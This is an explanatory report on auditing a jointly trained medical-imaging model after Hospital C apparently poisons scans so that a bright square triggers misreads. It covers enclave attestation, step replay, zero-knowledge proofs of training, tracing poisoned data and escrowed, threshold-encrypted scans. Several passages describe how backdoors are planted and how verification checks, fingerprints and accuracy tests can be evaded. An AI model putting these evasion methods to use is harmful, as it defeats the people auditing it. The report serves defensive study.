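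The worst-case guarantee that Liu and Sharma prove is also weaker than the simple formula. A replay compares the full optimiser state, but it checks the weights only through their fingerprint and one randomly chosen weight. The formula is reasonable for an ordinary swap of data, which normally changes the optimiser state as well. A more careful attacker could try to change only the weights, without altering the fingerprint. If such a change affected a tenth of the weights, a 1% replay rate would guarantee only a 0.1% chance of catching it at each step, and 500 false steps could escape with a probability of up to 61%. However, when Liu and Sharma tried to construct changes that evade the fingerprint, the check caught all the altered models they report.

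The design also depends on the attestor, the program that creates and signs the records. The attestor runs on the trainer's machine, where the trainer is assumed to control the training script, the data, the memory and the storage. The practical version hides the attestor's keys in deliberately obscure code. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge the attestor's behaviour, copy its code for use elsewhere or modify it unnoticed. This is a strong assumption about a cloud company that owns the machine and has months to study it. The hospitals could run the attestor in an enclave, but they would then depend on the chip again.

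Outsiders could also replay the training. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for a model owner who pays a provider to adapt an existing model. The provider saves the model at regular intervals and publishes a commitment to the saved versions. After the commitment is published, a public random number selects the intervals that a committee will repeat.

Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the committee cannot demand identical results. OVIG measures how much honest runs differ across ten types of processor, then rejects any larger difference. In tests, the system caught every deviation, wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest steps under fixed settings, and increased computation by 14.3%.

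OVIG does not require trust in the provider's machine, but it does require an honest majority on the committee. The committee must also have access to the training data, and Su and colleagues state that OVIG provides no data privacy during disputes. The hospitals could not use it in that form because every replay would show patients' scans to the committee. Training Witnesses avoids this problem by repeating the steps where the data already are. A committee could also replay steps in enclaves made by a different manufacturer, so that one broken chip design would not compromise both the original record and the check.

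### What a mathematical proof would cost

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation was correct without revealing the private data in it. The operator would prove that the training program, applied to the committed scans, produced the committed model. Nobody would have to trust a chip maker or show the scans to a committee.

Such a proof is quick to check but takes a lot of computation to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving one training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights took 22 minutes, with 16 images per step. Checking the proof took 103 milliseconds, however long the training had lasted. At 16 scans per step, one pass over the hospitals' million scans has 62,500 steps. At 22 minutes per step, proving that single pass would take more than two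 and a half years on one machine like the one used in the paper.

Newer systems can handle much larger models, but they are still slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives a proving time of two to four minutes per training step for language models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. These figures are for a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by changing only a small add-on to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, but Xia and colleagues could not find the model size for that result, so the two are hard to compare.

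*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes proving the training itself as prohibitively slow, and instead proves only how well the finished model does on examples that an auditor chooses. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. In the hospital case, this kind of proof could confirm that a secret model misreads scans with the square, but it would not connect the fault to anyone's data.

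In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving only randomly selected training steps. The trainer would commit to the dataset, starting weights and model design in advance, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the trainer's costs, mostly because the hardware has to give exactly repeatable results. Nobody has built the system. They expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 unsolved problems. Because it checks only a sample of steps, the system would also have trouble detecting poisoning concentrated in very few of them.

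For now, the hospitals would do better with an enclave's record and some replaying.

### Commit first, choose the test afterwards

A valid proof can still mislead if someone chose the data after learning what the auditor would check. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examined nine published schemes for certifying private models and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six are vulnerable if the auditor uses public test data, as the schemes' descriptions suggest.

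A dishonest model provider can defeat an accuracy test by obtaining the auditor's test examples and putting them in the training data with correct labels. Around each example, the provider adds near-identical ones that all carry the same label, whether or not it is right. An honest training program then produces a model that answers the test examples correctly and gives that one label almost everywhere else. In one experiment, such a model scored over 99% on the test and under 30% on fresh examples of the same kind, even though the proofs of training and accuracy were both correct.

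A single hospital has less power than this provider, who controls all the training data and the model. But Hospital C could still adapt its scans to a poison filter if it knew exactly which examples the others would use to test the filter. The hospitals should therefore commit to their data before anyone selects the tests. In practice, the order would be:

1. The hospitals log their commitments, and outside witnesses sign the log root.
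2. A public random draw fixes the order of the scans and selects the test examples from a pool that no contributor has seen.
3. The enclave trains the model, and the operator logs the training record.
4. A new random draw selects the steps to replay.

The operator must not be able to abandon a run after an unlucky draw and start again. With 100 false steps and a 1% replay rate, an operator who could restart would need fewer than three attempts on average to get a draw that missed every false step. Liu and Sharma's rules allow one registered attempt for each random starting value and treat an abandoned run as a failure.

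This order does not prevent every attack. Luck and colleagues also defeat a certificate of privacy without knowing any test data. They put several copies of a person's record in the training set, and because the privacy method adds only enough noise to hide one copy, the extra copies make the person easier to detect. Fresh test scans also would not have revealed the hospitals' backdoor unless one had the bright square in its corner.

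### If someone steals the chip's signing key

Attackers with physical access to a machine have extracted attestation keys from real chips, which lets them forge reports. The summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends enclosures that prevent such attacks or at least detect and record them.

A stolen key casts doubt on old records as well as new ones, because a signature does not prove when someone made it. A thief who gets the key in 2028 could forge a report of a 2026 training run and leave out Hospital C's poisoned batch. Hospital C could also cite the theft to claim that a genuine report is a forgery.

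The hospitals can protect old records by putting the training report in the contribution log as soon as the run ends and having outside witnesses sign the new root. A report logged before a chip's key is stolen remains trustworthy, and the thief cannot insert another one under a root that the witnesses have already signed. The hospitals should also log the chip's identity before training starts. Otherwise, a key stolen from any genuine chip of the same type might be enough to forge the report.

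None of this helps if the operator already had the key when training began, because the operator could then log a false report on time. The arbiter would have to repeat some of the training steps on other hardware and compare the results with weights saved during the run. This is possible only if somebody has kept those weights and the scans.

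## What is kept, in what form, and for how long

An arbiter can use the hashes in the contribution log to recognise the right scans, but cannot rebuild a scan from its hash. Someone therefore has to keep the scans, or something computed from them, until a dispute arises. Each hospital could keep its own scans, an escrow agent could store an encrypted copy of everything, or the training program could save small records derived from the scans and discard the scans themselves. The choice depends mainly on what evidence would be left if Hospital C turned out to be hostile, went bankrupt or closed.

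### Leaving the scans with the hospitals

CalTrain, the 2018 system by Gu and colleagues, relies on contributors to keep their own data. Like the hospitals, they send encrypted images to an enclave for training. Enclaves at the time had only 128 megabytes of protected memory, so CalTrain ran the model's first few layers inside the enclave and the rest outside. This slowed training by 6% to 22%, depending on how many layers ran inside.

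After training, a second enclave runs every training image through the finished model and saves a record with four parts:

- a fingerprint, which is the list of numbers the model computes for the image just before it turns them into an answer
- the image's label
- the contributor it came from
- a hash of the image

Unlike a hash, this kind of fingerprint changes only slightly when the image changes slightly. Two images have similar fingerprints if the model treats them alike, even when they look different to a person.

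If CalTrain had trained the hospitals' model, the radiologist could run one of her misread scans through it and submit the scan's fingerprint with the model's answer, "healthy". The database would compare that fingerprint with those of all the training scans labelled healthy and return the closest matches. If most of those came from Hospital C, the investigators would ask it for those few scans, hash them and compare the hashes with the stored ones. If the hospital had cleaned up a scan before handing it over, the hashes wouldn't match. All the other scans would stay private.

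Gu and colleagues tested the fingerprints on a face-recognition model that other researchers had backdoored to identify any face with a small stamp in the bottom right corner as the actor A.J. Buckley. For several stamped test photos, they looked up the nine closest matches in a mix of the poisoned images and Buckley's ordinary training photos. For a photo of the director Ridley Scott, all nine were poisoned images. For a photo of Buckley himself, all nine were ordinary photos of him, which makes sense because the model's answer was correct. For the actress Eleanor Tomlinson, the matches included poisoned images and three photos of women that the original dataset had wrongly labelled as Buckley. The paper presents these cases as representative but gives no overall success rate.

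Gu and colleagues then went through Buckley's 1,000 training images by hand. Only 49.7% were correct photos of him, and 24.3% were apparently mislabelled. They could not view the other 26.0% because the dataset consisted of web links and the links to those images were dead.

Careless labelling can therefore produce a close match just as an attack can, and someone has to look at the images to tell the difference. That becomes impossible when the links are dead. A quarter of the images had disappeared within about three years of the dataset's release, although nobody was trying to hide anything.

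In CalTrain, Gu and colleagues assume that contributors will cooperate with an investigation and hand over whatever it requires, and they offer no other way to deal with missing images. An honest hospital with a labelling problem might cooperate, but a guilty Hospital C could claim to have lost the scans. If Hospital C had gone bankrupt, its administrator might have wiped the disks before selling them. The records would still list Hospital C as the source of the closest matches, but nobody could find out what those scans showed.

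The fingerprints also need protection. Gu and colleagues argue that nobody can turn them back into images, because the operator never sees the model's first layers and the contributors never see the database. But a contributor who colludes with the operator has access to both. CalTrain also leaves the labels unencrypted, so in the hospital case the cloud company could count each hospital's tumour patients.

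### Keeping only derived records

UTrace, by Rose and colleagues, avoids this dependence on the contributors by saving gradients during training. The gradient for a training image has one number for each weight in the model, showing how that weight would have to change for the model to fit the image better. When someone reports a misread scan, an investigator can compute the scan's gradient and look for training scans whose gradients point in a similar direction, because those scans pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

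Full gradients take up far too much space. The main experiments used an image classifier with about 11 million weights and recorded gradients at 50 points during training. That comes to 550 million numbers per image, or 2.2 gigabytes, for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. UTrace shrinks the record in two steps:

1. Keep only the part of the gradient that belongs to the model's final layer, about 5,130 numbers for this classifier. Rose and colleagues found that this generally made tracing only slightly less effective.
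2. Replace those numbers with 64 random weighted sums of them, which is called a random projection.

This leaves 64 × 50 = 3,200 numbers per image, or 12.8 kilobytes at four bytes each. For a simpler dataset of clothing images, Rose and colleagues used eight sums at each point, or 400 numbers per image.

The random sums work because they preserve similarity on average. Let *u* and *v* be two gradients and *G* the matrix of random weights. The dot product *u*·*v* is the usual measure of how far two vectors point the same way. If the entries of *G* are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/64, the expected value of (*Gu*)·(*Gv*) is *u*·*v*. For two unrelated gradients of length 1, one projection is typically off by about 1/√64 = 0.125. UTrace draws a new matrix at each of the 50 points, so the errors partly cancel, and the error of the average is about 0.125/√50 = 0.018.

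The record must also include the model's weights at each point, because the investigator needs them to compute the gradient of the misread scan. With the same model and settings, the projected gradients for the hospitals' million scans would take up 12.8 gigabytes, and the saved weights about 2.2 gigabytes.

Computing time is a bigger obstacle for the hospitals than space. A final-layer gradient takes about as much work as running the model on the scan once, which is roughly a third of the work of training on it. Computing gradients for every scan at 50 points would take about as much work as 17 passes of training, and the hospitals' program makes only three. Even at nine points, the extra work would equal that of all three passes.

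The arbiter can use these records to estimate which hospital's data pushed the model towards the wrong answer, but cannot see the bright square. Deliberate poisoning by Hospital C and an honest labelling mistake at Hospital D could leave very similar numbers. The arbiter also cannot check whether a label was wrong, or apply a new method of analysis that needs the images. Someone also has to choose the recording points before anyone knows about the attack, and Rose and colleagues warn that evenly spaced points may work poorly if the model learns the attack very early or very late.

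Even derived records can leak private data. *LLM Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on language models, describes how a thief can recover training data from a stolen gradient by adjusting a dummy input until its gradient matches the stolen one. In *CENSOR*'s (2025) tests, reconstruction became harder as the model neared the end of training, but UTrace saves gradients from the whole run. Sixty-four random sums contain far less information than a full gradient, but publishing them would still be unwise.

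Another option is to keep almost nothing. Liu and Sharma's system can check its training records as they appear, without storing all of them. This saves space, but the arbiter then has no scans to examine eight months later.

### Keeping an encrypted copy of everything

The hospitals' 500 gigabytes of scans, at half a megabyte each, fit on one ordinary disk. The salts and a separate encryption key for every scan add well under a gigabyte. Three copies in different places would need 1.5 terabytes. If the scans were three-dimensional, with 200 half-megabyte slices each, one copy would take 100 terabytes, a noticeable but manageable expense for five hospitals.

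| What someone keeps | If Hospital C is hostile | If Hospital C is bankrupt or gone | Size for a million scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| CalTrain's records, with the scans left at the hospitals | C can refuse to hand over scans or claim to have lost them | The scans may be gone, but the records still name C | 10.5 GB of fingerprints, plus each hospital's own scans |
| UTrace's records only | The records survive, but nobody can look at a scan | The records survive, but nobody can look at a scan | About 15 GB |
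| A full encrypted copy with an escrow agent | The arbiter can examine C's scans without C's help | The arbiter can examine C's scans if someone else pays the agent | 500 GB per copy |

The hospitals should keep the full copy, because it is the only option that lets the arbiter see the square on the scans without Hospital C's cooperation. It also removes most of the need to compute gradients during training. If the escrow agent stores the model's weights from several points in the run, the arbiter can compute gradients later for just the suspect scans.

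The main drawback is the risk to patients, since a thief who got both the copy and the key would have a million scans. The escrow agent could also fail. The hospitals should pay for the whole storage period in advance and use two agents that do not share a parent company or a data centre.

### Checking a deposit that nobody may read

Hospital C could send marked tumour scans to the enclave and clean ones to the escrow agent. It could even send the agent random bytes, because well-encrypted data also looks random.

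The simplest remedy is to have the enclave make the deposit. It already decrypts each batch and compares it with the commitment in the log. It can then do the following:

1. Create a new key for each scan, and use it to encrypt the scan together with its label and salt.
2. Encrypt each of these keys so that only the trustees, acting together, can recover it.
3. Hash the encrypted batch, and put this hash in the signed training report next to the batch's position in the log.
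4. Send the encrypted batch to the escrow agent, which hashes it and signs a receipt if the hash matches.

The program must encrypt the same copy of the scan that it trains on. If it fetched the batch again to encrypt it, the operator and Hospital C could supply different data. The operator could also fail to forward the encrypted batch, so the enclave should not release the finished model until it has a receipt for every batch. This gives all five hospitals a reason to make sure the deposit arrives. Giving every scan its own key lets the trustees open 50 scans without exposing the other 999,950.

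If the hospitals don't want to trust the chip for this, each one can encrypt its own scans and supply a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext matches its commitment. For a logged commitment *c* and a deposited ciphertext *d*, Hospital C would prove that it knows a scan *m*, a salt *r* and a key *k* such that H(*r*, *m*) = *c* and encrypting (*r*, *m*) with *k* gives *d*. The proof must also show that the trustees can recover *k*, since otherwise the deposit could be correct but impossible to open.

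The proof takes a great deal of computation because it has to cover the encryption and every operation in every block of data that is hashed. SHA-256, a common hash function, processes data in 64-byte blocks, so a half-megabyte scan has about 7,800 blocks and a million such scans have about 7.8 billion.

Proving only a random sample of the scans would take much less work. Suppose the hospitals hand in their deposits, and a public random draw then selects 2% of the scans for proof. For Hospital C, that is 4,000 of 200,000 scans. If C has replaced all 250 poisoned scans in its deposit, the chance that the draw includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.98^250, or 99.4%. Replacing fewer would lower the risk of getting caught but leave some poisoned scans for the arbiter to find. The hospitals would still need the enclave's training report, because the proof links the deposit only to the log.

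A correct deposit can later go missing. The hospitals can test the escrow agent by asking for randomly chosen blocks of the encrypted data, along with the hashes that connect each block to the root of a Merkle tree. An agent that has lost 1% of the blocks has a 99.3% chance of failing at least one of 500 such requests. The hospitals should also add a few dummy scans that show no real patient to the deposit. Once a year, the trustees can decrypt one of them to confirm that their keys still work.

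### Lessons from domain names

Internet registries have used data escrow on a large scale for years. A registry is a company that runs a domain ending such as .org and keeps the database of who holds each name. ICANN, which coordinates domain names, requires registries to deposit copies of this database so that another company can take over if one fails. The standard agreement that ICANN's board approved in March gives a new registry 14 days from the launch of its ending to comply (ICANN, 2026).

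The contract wording in Law Insider's *Data Escrow Requirements Clause Samples* requires the registry to hire an independent escrow agent and name ICANN as a third-party beneficiary, which generally allows ICANN to enforce the escrow contract without being a party to it. Under ICANN's *Registry Outreach Contractual Compliance*, registries make a deposit every day, with a full copy due by 23:59 UTC on Sundays. On other days they can send just the changes, in a format defined by the IETF's *Registry Data Escrow* (2020).

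The escrow agent checks each deposit. ICANN (2007) reports that the agent decrypted the file to confirm that it came from the registry, then destroyed the decrypted copy. Most agreements also called for a program to check the file's format and count its records. For registrars, the companies that sell domain names to the public, a single faulty record makes the whole deposit fail (ICANN, 2024).

In agreements for .com and .net collected by Law Insider, the agent has 48 hours to tell the registry and ICANN about a failed check. Lozano's specification for these reports requires the agent to notify ICANN of each deposit it processes, whether or not the deposit passes. *ICANN Registry Interfaces* (Lozano and Alvarez, 2026) updated the specification in June.

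An agreement reproduced in Law Insider's *Delivery by Escrow Agent to ICANN* sets out what ICANN must provide to obtain the data after a registry's contract ends. The list includes:

- a statement that ICANN has already notified the registry in writing that the contract has ended
- a written demand for the deposits
- a promise to use the data only as the registry agreement permits
- a cheque for $100, from either the registry or ICANN

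For registrars, the 2024 rules require the agent to release the records within 24 hours of a digitally signed notice from ICANN.

The hospitals should copy the reporting rule. If the escrow agent notifies all five hospitals and the arbiter about every batch, they will learn of a missing deposit before the model goes into use. The payment rule is sensible too, since a bankrupt hospital should not be able to block an opening by not paying a fee. Another useful Law Insider clause requires the agent to tell the registry promptly if a court orders it to disclose a deposit. Police and lawyers in unrelated cases would be interested in patient scans, and the hospitals would want time to object.

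Other parts of ICANN's scheme do not suit the hospitals. ICANN's agent can decrypt a deposit to check it, but the hospitals' agent must never see the scans, so the enclave has to check their format before encrypting them. Daily deposits are unnecessary because the training data do not change after the run ends. ICANN also needs the data to keep a service running, just as a software customer needs escrowed source code when its supplier fails. A failed registry may have little reason to resist the release, but Hospital C might be financially sound and have strong reasons to prevent it, so no step should require the hospital's consent.

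### How long to keep the deposit

The registry clauses require the agent to keep each deposit for one year. This is reasonable for registries because a newer full copy arrives every week, but the hospitals have only one deposit per training run. If testing takes four months and the radiologist finds the square eight months after that, a one-year period would expire just as she reports it.

A fixed deletion date helps an attacker who knows it, because the attacker can wait to use the backdoor until the escrow agent has deleted the evidence. The agent should therefore keep the deposit for as long as anyone uses the model, plus perhaps a year for harm discovered late.

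Clinics may want to use the model for ten years, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids keeping identifiable personal data for longer than their purpose requires. The hospitals can limit how long the data are kept by writing a retirement date for the model into the clinics' licences, for example three years after release. The escrow agent would then delete the deposit after four years. A clinic that keeps using the model after its retirement date would have to accept that nobody can trace a later attack.

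A report of a suspected backdoor should pause deletion of the batches that might be relevant until the case is over. Each pause should require the arbiter's approval and expire after a few months unless the arbiter renews it, so that repeated false reports don't keep patient data in storage forever.

### When a patient withdraws

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain situations. One is when a hospital relied on a patient's consent, the patient withdraws it, and the hospital has no other legal ground for keeping the data. The right does not apply to data needed to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

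Once the radiologist has reported the square, the hospitals have a strong argument for keeping the suspect scans under this exception. The argument is much weaker for a million scans kept in case an attack is discovered later. The hospitals should therefore establish a legal basis for the deposit before training starts and tell patients about it, rather than rely on the exception for everything.

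Destroying a scan's key is easier than deleting the scan from every copy and backup. The escrow agent can store the encrypted scan keys in a table separate from the scans. At about 100 bytes per key, the table for a million scans takes up only 100 megabytes, so the agent can quickly remove an entry from every copy. The encrypted scan may remain on an old backup, but nobody can read it. The hospital must also delete its own copy of the salt, so that the hash left in the log is useless.

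Destroying the key makes the scan unreadable only if no other copy of the key exists, which is impossible to prove. The encryption also has to remain secure for as long as the scan is sensitive. The GDPR does not say whether destroying a key counts as erasure, so the hospitals should ask their data protection authority before they rely on it.

A few withdrawals do little harm to the evidence. A withdrawn scan's hash stays in the log, so the arbiter can still verify the other 999 scans in its batch. If 1% of patients withdraw at random, Hospital C's deposit loses two or three of its 250 poisoned scans, and plenty remain to show the pattern.

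Losing scans disrupts replays of the training much more. Each step uses 256 scans, and an exact replay needs all of them. After 1% of the scans have gone, the chance that a given step is still complete is 0.99^256, or about 8%. The hospitals should therefore do any random replays soon after training.

Hospital C could also abuse the procedure by faking withdrawal requests from the 250 patients whose scans it had poisoned. That many requests might not arouse suspicion, because even 1% of its 200,000 patients is 2,000 people. Someone outside Hospital C, such as a privacy officer whom the hospitals appoint jointly, should confirm each request with the patient. The agent should also log every deletion, identifying the scan by its commitment rather than the patient's name. The GDPR normally allows one month to act on a request, so the agent can process deletions in monthly batches, which gives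 the officer time to check them.

The hospitals could keep UTrace's records for deleted scans as a further safeguard. The arbiter could then see that 250 missing scans from Hospital C had all pushed the model towards the same wrong answer. With nine recording points, these records would take up about 2.3 kilobytes per scan. However, they come from the patient's data, so the right to erasure may cover them too if someone can still connect them to the patient.

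## Splitting the decryption key among several holders

When the hospitals divide the decryption key among the trustees, they have to set a threshold, the number of trustees who must act together. A few corrupt trustees can open the deposit secretly if the threshold is too low, and one lost share can lock it for good if the threshold is too high.

### Envelope encryption

In envelope encryption, each scan is encrypted with its own data key, a random 32-byte number, and the enclave then encrypts that key with the escrow's public key. Anyone can encrypt with a public key, but decrypting requires the matching private key, which the trustees hold in shares.

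To open one of Hospital C's batches, the trustees unlock its 1,000 data keys, which a computer can do in seconds. The arbiter then uses the keys to decrypt the scans, so the trustees never need to see them.

The trustees also have to know which data key they are unlocking. With some common encryption methods, anyone can alter a locked key without changing the data key inside, so someone could disguise a locked key from Hospital D as one from Hospital C. To prevent this, the enclave can put a hash of every locked key in the signed training report, and the trustees can refuse any key whose hash does not belong to the batch they agreed to open.

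### Sharing a secret among five trustees

Adi Shamir's secret sharing scheme, published in 1979, relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two. The secret is the parabola's value at zero, and each trustee gets one other point.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five trustees should be able to recover it. All the arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. A dealer picks two random numbers, 3 and 5, and forms the polynomial f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x². Trustee 2's share is f(2) = 7 + 6 + 20 = 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. The full set of shares is:

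| Trustee | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 15 | 16 | 10 | 14 | 11 |

For any polynomial f(x) = a + bx + cx², the combination 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3) equals a, because the terms with b and c cancel. Trustees 1, 2 and 3 therefore compute 3·15 − 3·16 + 10 = 7. Other groups use different multipliers. Trustees 3, 4 and 5 compute 10·10 − 15·14 + 6·11 = −44, and adding 51, a multiple of 17, gives 7 again.

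Trustees 1 and 2 can't learn anything about the secret by combining only their two shares. They can calculate that it equals the third share plus 3·15 − 3·16, or the third share minus 3, modulo 17. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, so the secret could be too. Real systems replace 17 with a prime of about 77 digits, and two shares still give no information about the secret, however powerful the computer.

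### Decrypting without assembling the key

If three trustees assembled the private key on a laptop, that laptop could decrypt a million scans, even if the trustees had agreed to open only 50. Threshold decryption lets them unlock one data key without assembling the private key.

ElGamal encryption shows how this works. It uses a public number g, whose powers repeat after 17 steps in this small example. The private key is 7 and the public key is K = g⁷. To encrypt a data key m, the enclave picks a random number r and stores two values, c = gʳ and m·Kʳ. Anyone who knows c⁷ can divide the second value by it to recover m, because c⁷ = g⁷ʳ = Kʳ.

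Each trustee raises c to the power of its own share and sends the result to a combiner. Trustees 1, 2 and 3 send c¹⁵, c¹⁶ and c¹⁰, and the combiner computes:

(c¹⁵)³ · (c¹⁶)⁻³ · c¹⁰ = c⁴⁵⁻⁴⁸⁺¹⁰ = c⁷

The result unlocks only this data key. The combiner cannot feasibly work out the private key or the shares from these values when the numbers are as large as those in real systems.

In the hospitals' case, the arbiter should combine the trustees' results, and the trustees should send them over encrypted connections, since anyone who sees three results can do the same calculation. A trustee might also send a wrong result, by mistake or to sabotage the opening. In a robust scheme, each trustee attaches a proof that its result is correct, so the arbiter can ignore a bad result and ask another trustee.

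### Creating the key without a dealer

The dealer in the example knows the secret and could keep a copy. The trustees can avoid this by creating the key together. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, in *REACTIVE*, a study of trustees in electronic elections, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each trustee picks a random secret and a random polynomial with that secret as its value at zero.
2. Each trustee publishes g raised to the power of each of the polynomial's coefficients.
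3. Each trustee privately sends every other trustee one point on its polynomial.
4. The recipients check the points against the published values.
5. Each trustee adds up its points, including the one on its own polynomial, and the total is its share of the joint key.

If the five secrets are 4, 9, 1, 12 and 15, the joint private key is their sum, 41, which is 7 modulo 17. Nobody ever computes this sum. The public key is the product of the five values published for the secrets.

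A trustee that publishes last may be able to cheat. Benaloh and colleagues describe a case with three trustees, all of whom must take part in decryption. The third waits for the other two to publish, then chooses its own values so that the product is a public key whose private key it already knows. It can also make the honest trustee's check succeed. This attack fails if the number of honest trustees who check their points is at least the threshold. With a threshold of three out of five, the procedure is safe against two dishonest trustees because the other three are honest. With a threshold of four out of five, it might not be safe, because three dishonest trustees would leave only two honest ones.

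The general remedy is for each trustee to prove that it knows its own secret, as the voting software ElectionGuard requires. Another system, Belenios, cites a paper for its key generation that Benaloh and colleagues found to describe the insecure version. Belenios itself adds a different proof that prevents the attack.

The trustees must also make sure the enclave uses their public key, because the operator could otherwise substitute its own and read the whole deposit. If the key is part of the agreed training program, the attestation covers it.

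### Choosing the threshold

Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance of losing its share and, separately, a 2% chance of being corruptible. If the threshold is *t* out of *n*, the deposit becomes unreadable when more than *n* − *t* trustees lose their shares. An improper opening requires at least *t* corrupt trustees.

| Threshold | Deposit lost | Improper opening possible |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 2% |
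| 3-of-3 | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 4-of-5 | 2.3% | 0.00008% |

Requiring all three trustees strongly protects against a secret opening, but it makes losing the deposit nearly three times as likely as with a single holder. The 3-of-5 arrangement reduces both risks compared with 2-of-3, but it requires finding two more trustees.

Corrupt trustees could also refuse to open the deposit, which a guilty Hospital C would probably want. Under 3-of-3, it would need to bribe only one trustee, and the chance that at least one of the three is corruptible is 5.9%. Under 3-of-5, it would need to bribe three, and the chance that at least three of the five are corruptible is 0.008%. The hospitals should therefore choose 3-of-5.

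These figures depend on the trustees failing independently, which is the weakest assumption in the calculation. If all five run the same software, and a faulty update has a 1% chance of erasing every share, the chance of losing the deposit rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. If the software also has a 1% chance of leaking every share, the chance of an improper opening rises about 130-fold, from 0.008% to 1%. Adding more trustees with the same software would not reduce these shared risks.

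Real elections suggest this is a common problem. Benaloh and colleagues report that trustees typically all use the same software, and often press whichever buttons the organisers tell them to. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens served as trustees on devices with pre-installed software. The election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with thumb drives containing copies of the keys. Decryption mathematically required several trustees, but anyone who opened the safes could have obtained all the keys.

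The Swiss Post voting system does better on software diversity. Swiss Post runs four key-holding machines, each on a different operating system, but it controls all four. The cantons hold further keys.

For the hospitals, independence means that the trustees have different employers, software suppliers and backup providers, and that nobody keeps a spare copy of all the shares. The trustees also need a way to notice unusual requests, such as a shared log, because Benaloh and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would notice if an authority asked for extra decryptions.

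### The election that nobody could count

In 2025 a 3-of-3 arrangement failed at the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the leading cryptography conferences. According to digit.fyi, its members voted online from 17 October to 16 November to elect three directors and four officers. They used Helios, which adds up encrypted votes so that the trustees need to decrypt only the totals.

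The three members of the election committee served as trustees. IACR (2025) said in a statement on 21 November that decryption required all three, so that no two could collude to read individual votes or determine the outcome. Two trustees uploaded their decryption shares. The third had irretrievably lost their private key, which the committee called "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", so nobody could decrypt the result.

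The committee declared the election void and began a new one the same day, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) identifies Moti Yung, a well-known cryptographer, as the trustee who lost the key. Yung resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. For the rerun, the committee adopted a 2-of-3 threshold and promised the trustees a written procedure for handling their keys.

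Readers of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the original rule was meant to prevent. One proposed a 3-of-5 rule instead. At the failure rates in the table, the IACR's change reduces the chance of losing the result from 14.3% to 0.7%, but makes collusion about 150 times as likely.

The software may have encouraged the original choice. Speakers on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever's *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) say that Helios did not support a threshold below the full number of trustees. Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple workaround in which three trustees sit at a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Each trustee then holds two of the three keys, so any two trustees have all three between them.

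Unlike the IACR, which could ask its members to vote again, the hospitals cannot recreate a lost deposit, so they should find out about a missing share before they need it. The yearly test decryption of a dummy scan can reveal every missing share only if all five trustees take part, because a test with three would succeed even if the other two had lost their shares.

Regular tests matter because lost shares accumulate. Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance of losing its share every year, and the escrow agent keeps the deposit for four years. Without tests, each trustee has an 18.5% chance of losing its share over that period, and a 3-of-5 deposit has a 4.7% chance of becoming unreadable. If the trustees test every year and replace any missing shares, the deposit's chance of becoming unreadable falls to about 0.5%.

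### When trustees sell their access

Three corrupt trustees in a 3-of-5 scheme can sell their access as well as use it themselves. In the small example, trustees 1, 2 and 3 can compute the private key, 7, and sell it. Any other three would compute the same key, so it doesn't identify the sellers. They could also work out the whole polynomial, compute the shares held by trustees 4 and 5, which are 14 and 11, and sell those to cast suspicion on them.

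Boneh, Partap and Rotem (2024), in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, describe this as a risk-free profit for the sellers. They propose a way to trace a decoder, a program that the sellers build from their shares to decrypt whatever the buyer gives it. Even if the sellers have scrambled the program to hide the shares inside, an investigator who gets a copy from a whistleblower can run it and watch how it responds.

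Each trustee receives a codeword, a string of 0s and 1s. For each position in the codeword, the trustee gets a left key if the digit is 0 and a right key if it is 1. Each data key is locked using one random position, and the locked key has a left part and a right part. Any three trustees can unlock it, whatever mixture of left and right keys they hold.

The investigator makes test messages for one position and replaces the right part with random data. If all the sellers have left keys there, the decoder cannot detect the change and keeps working. If they all have right keys, it fails. So if the decoder still works, at least one seller has a 0 (a left key) at that position, and if it fails, at least one has a 1 (a right key). The investigator records the digit and repeats the test for every position.

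In a small example from Boneh and colleagues, two sellers have the codewords 00110 and 10100. These agree on the second, third and fifth digits, so the investigator's word must have 0, 1 and 0 there, which leaves four possibilities: 00100, 00110, 10100 and 10110. Real codewords are much longer and are designed so that an investigator can trace any such mixture to at least one seller, with only a tiny chance of accusing an innocent trustee.

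The original scheme requires a secret tracing key, so the trustees must rely on whoever holds it. *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption* (Canard, Papon and Phan, 2025) removes this dependence with a different kind of code that lets anyone do the tracing.

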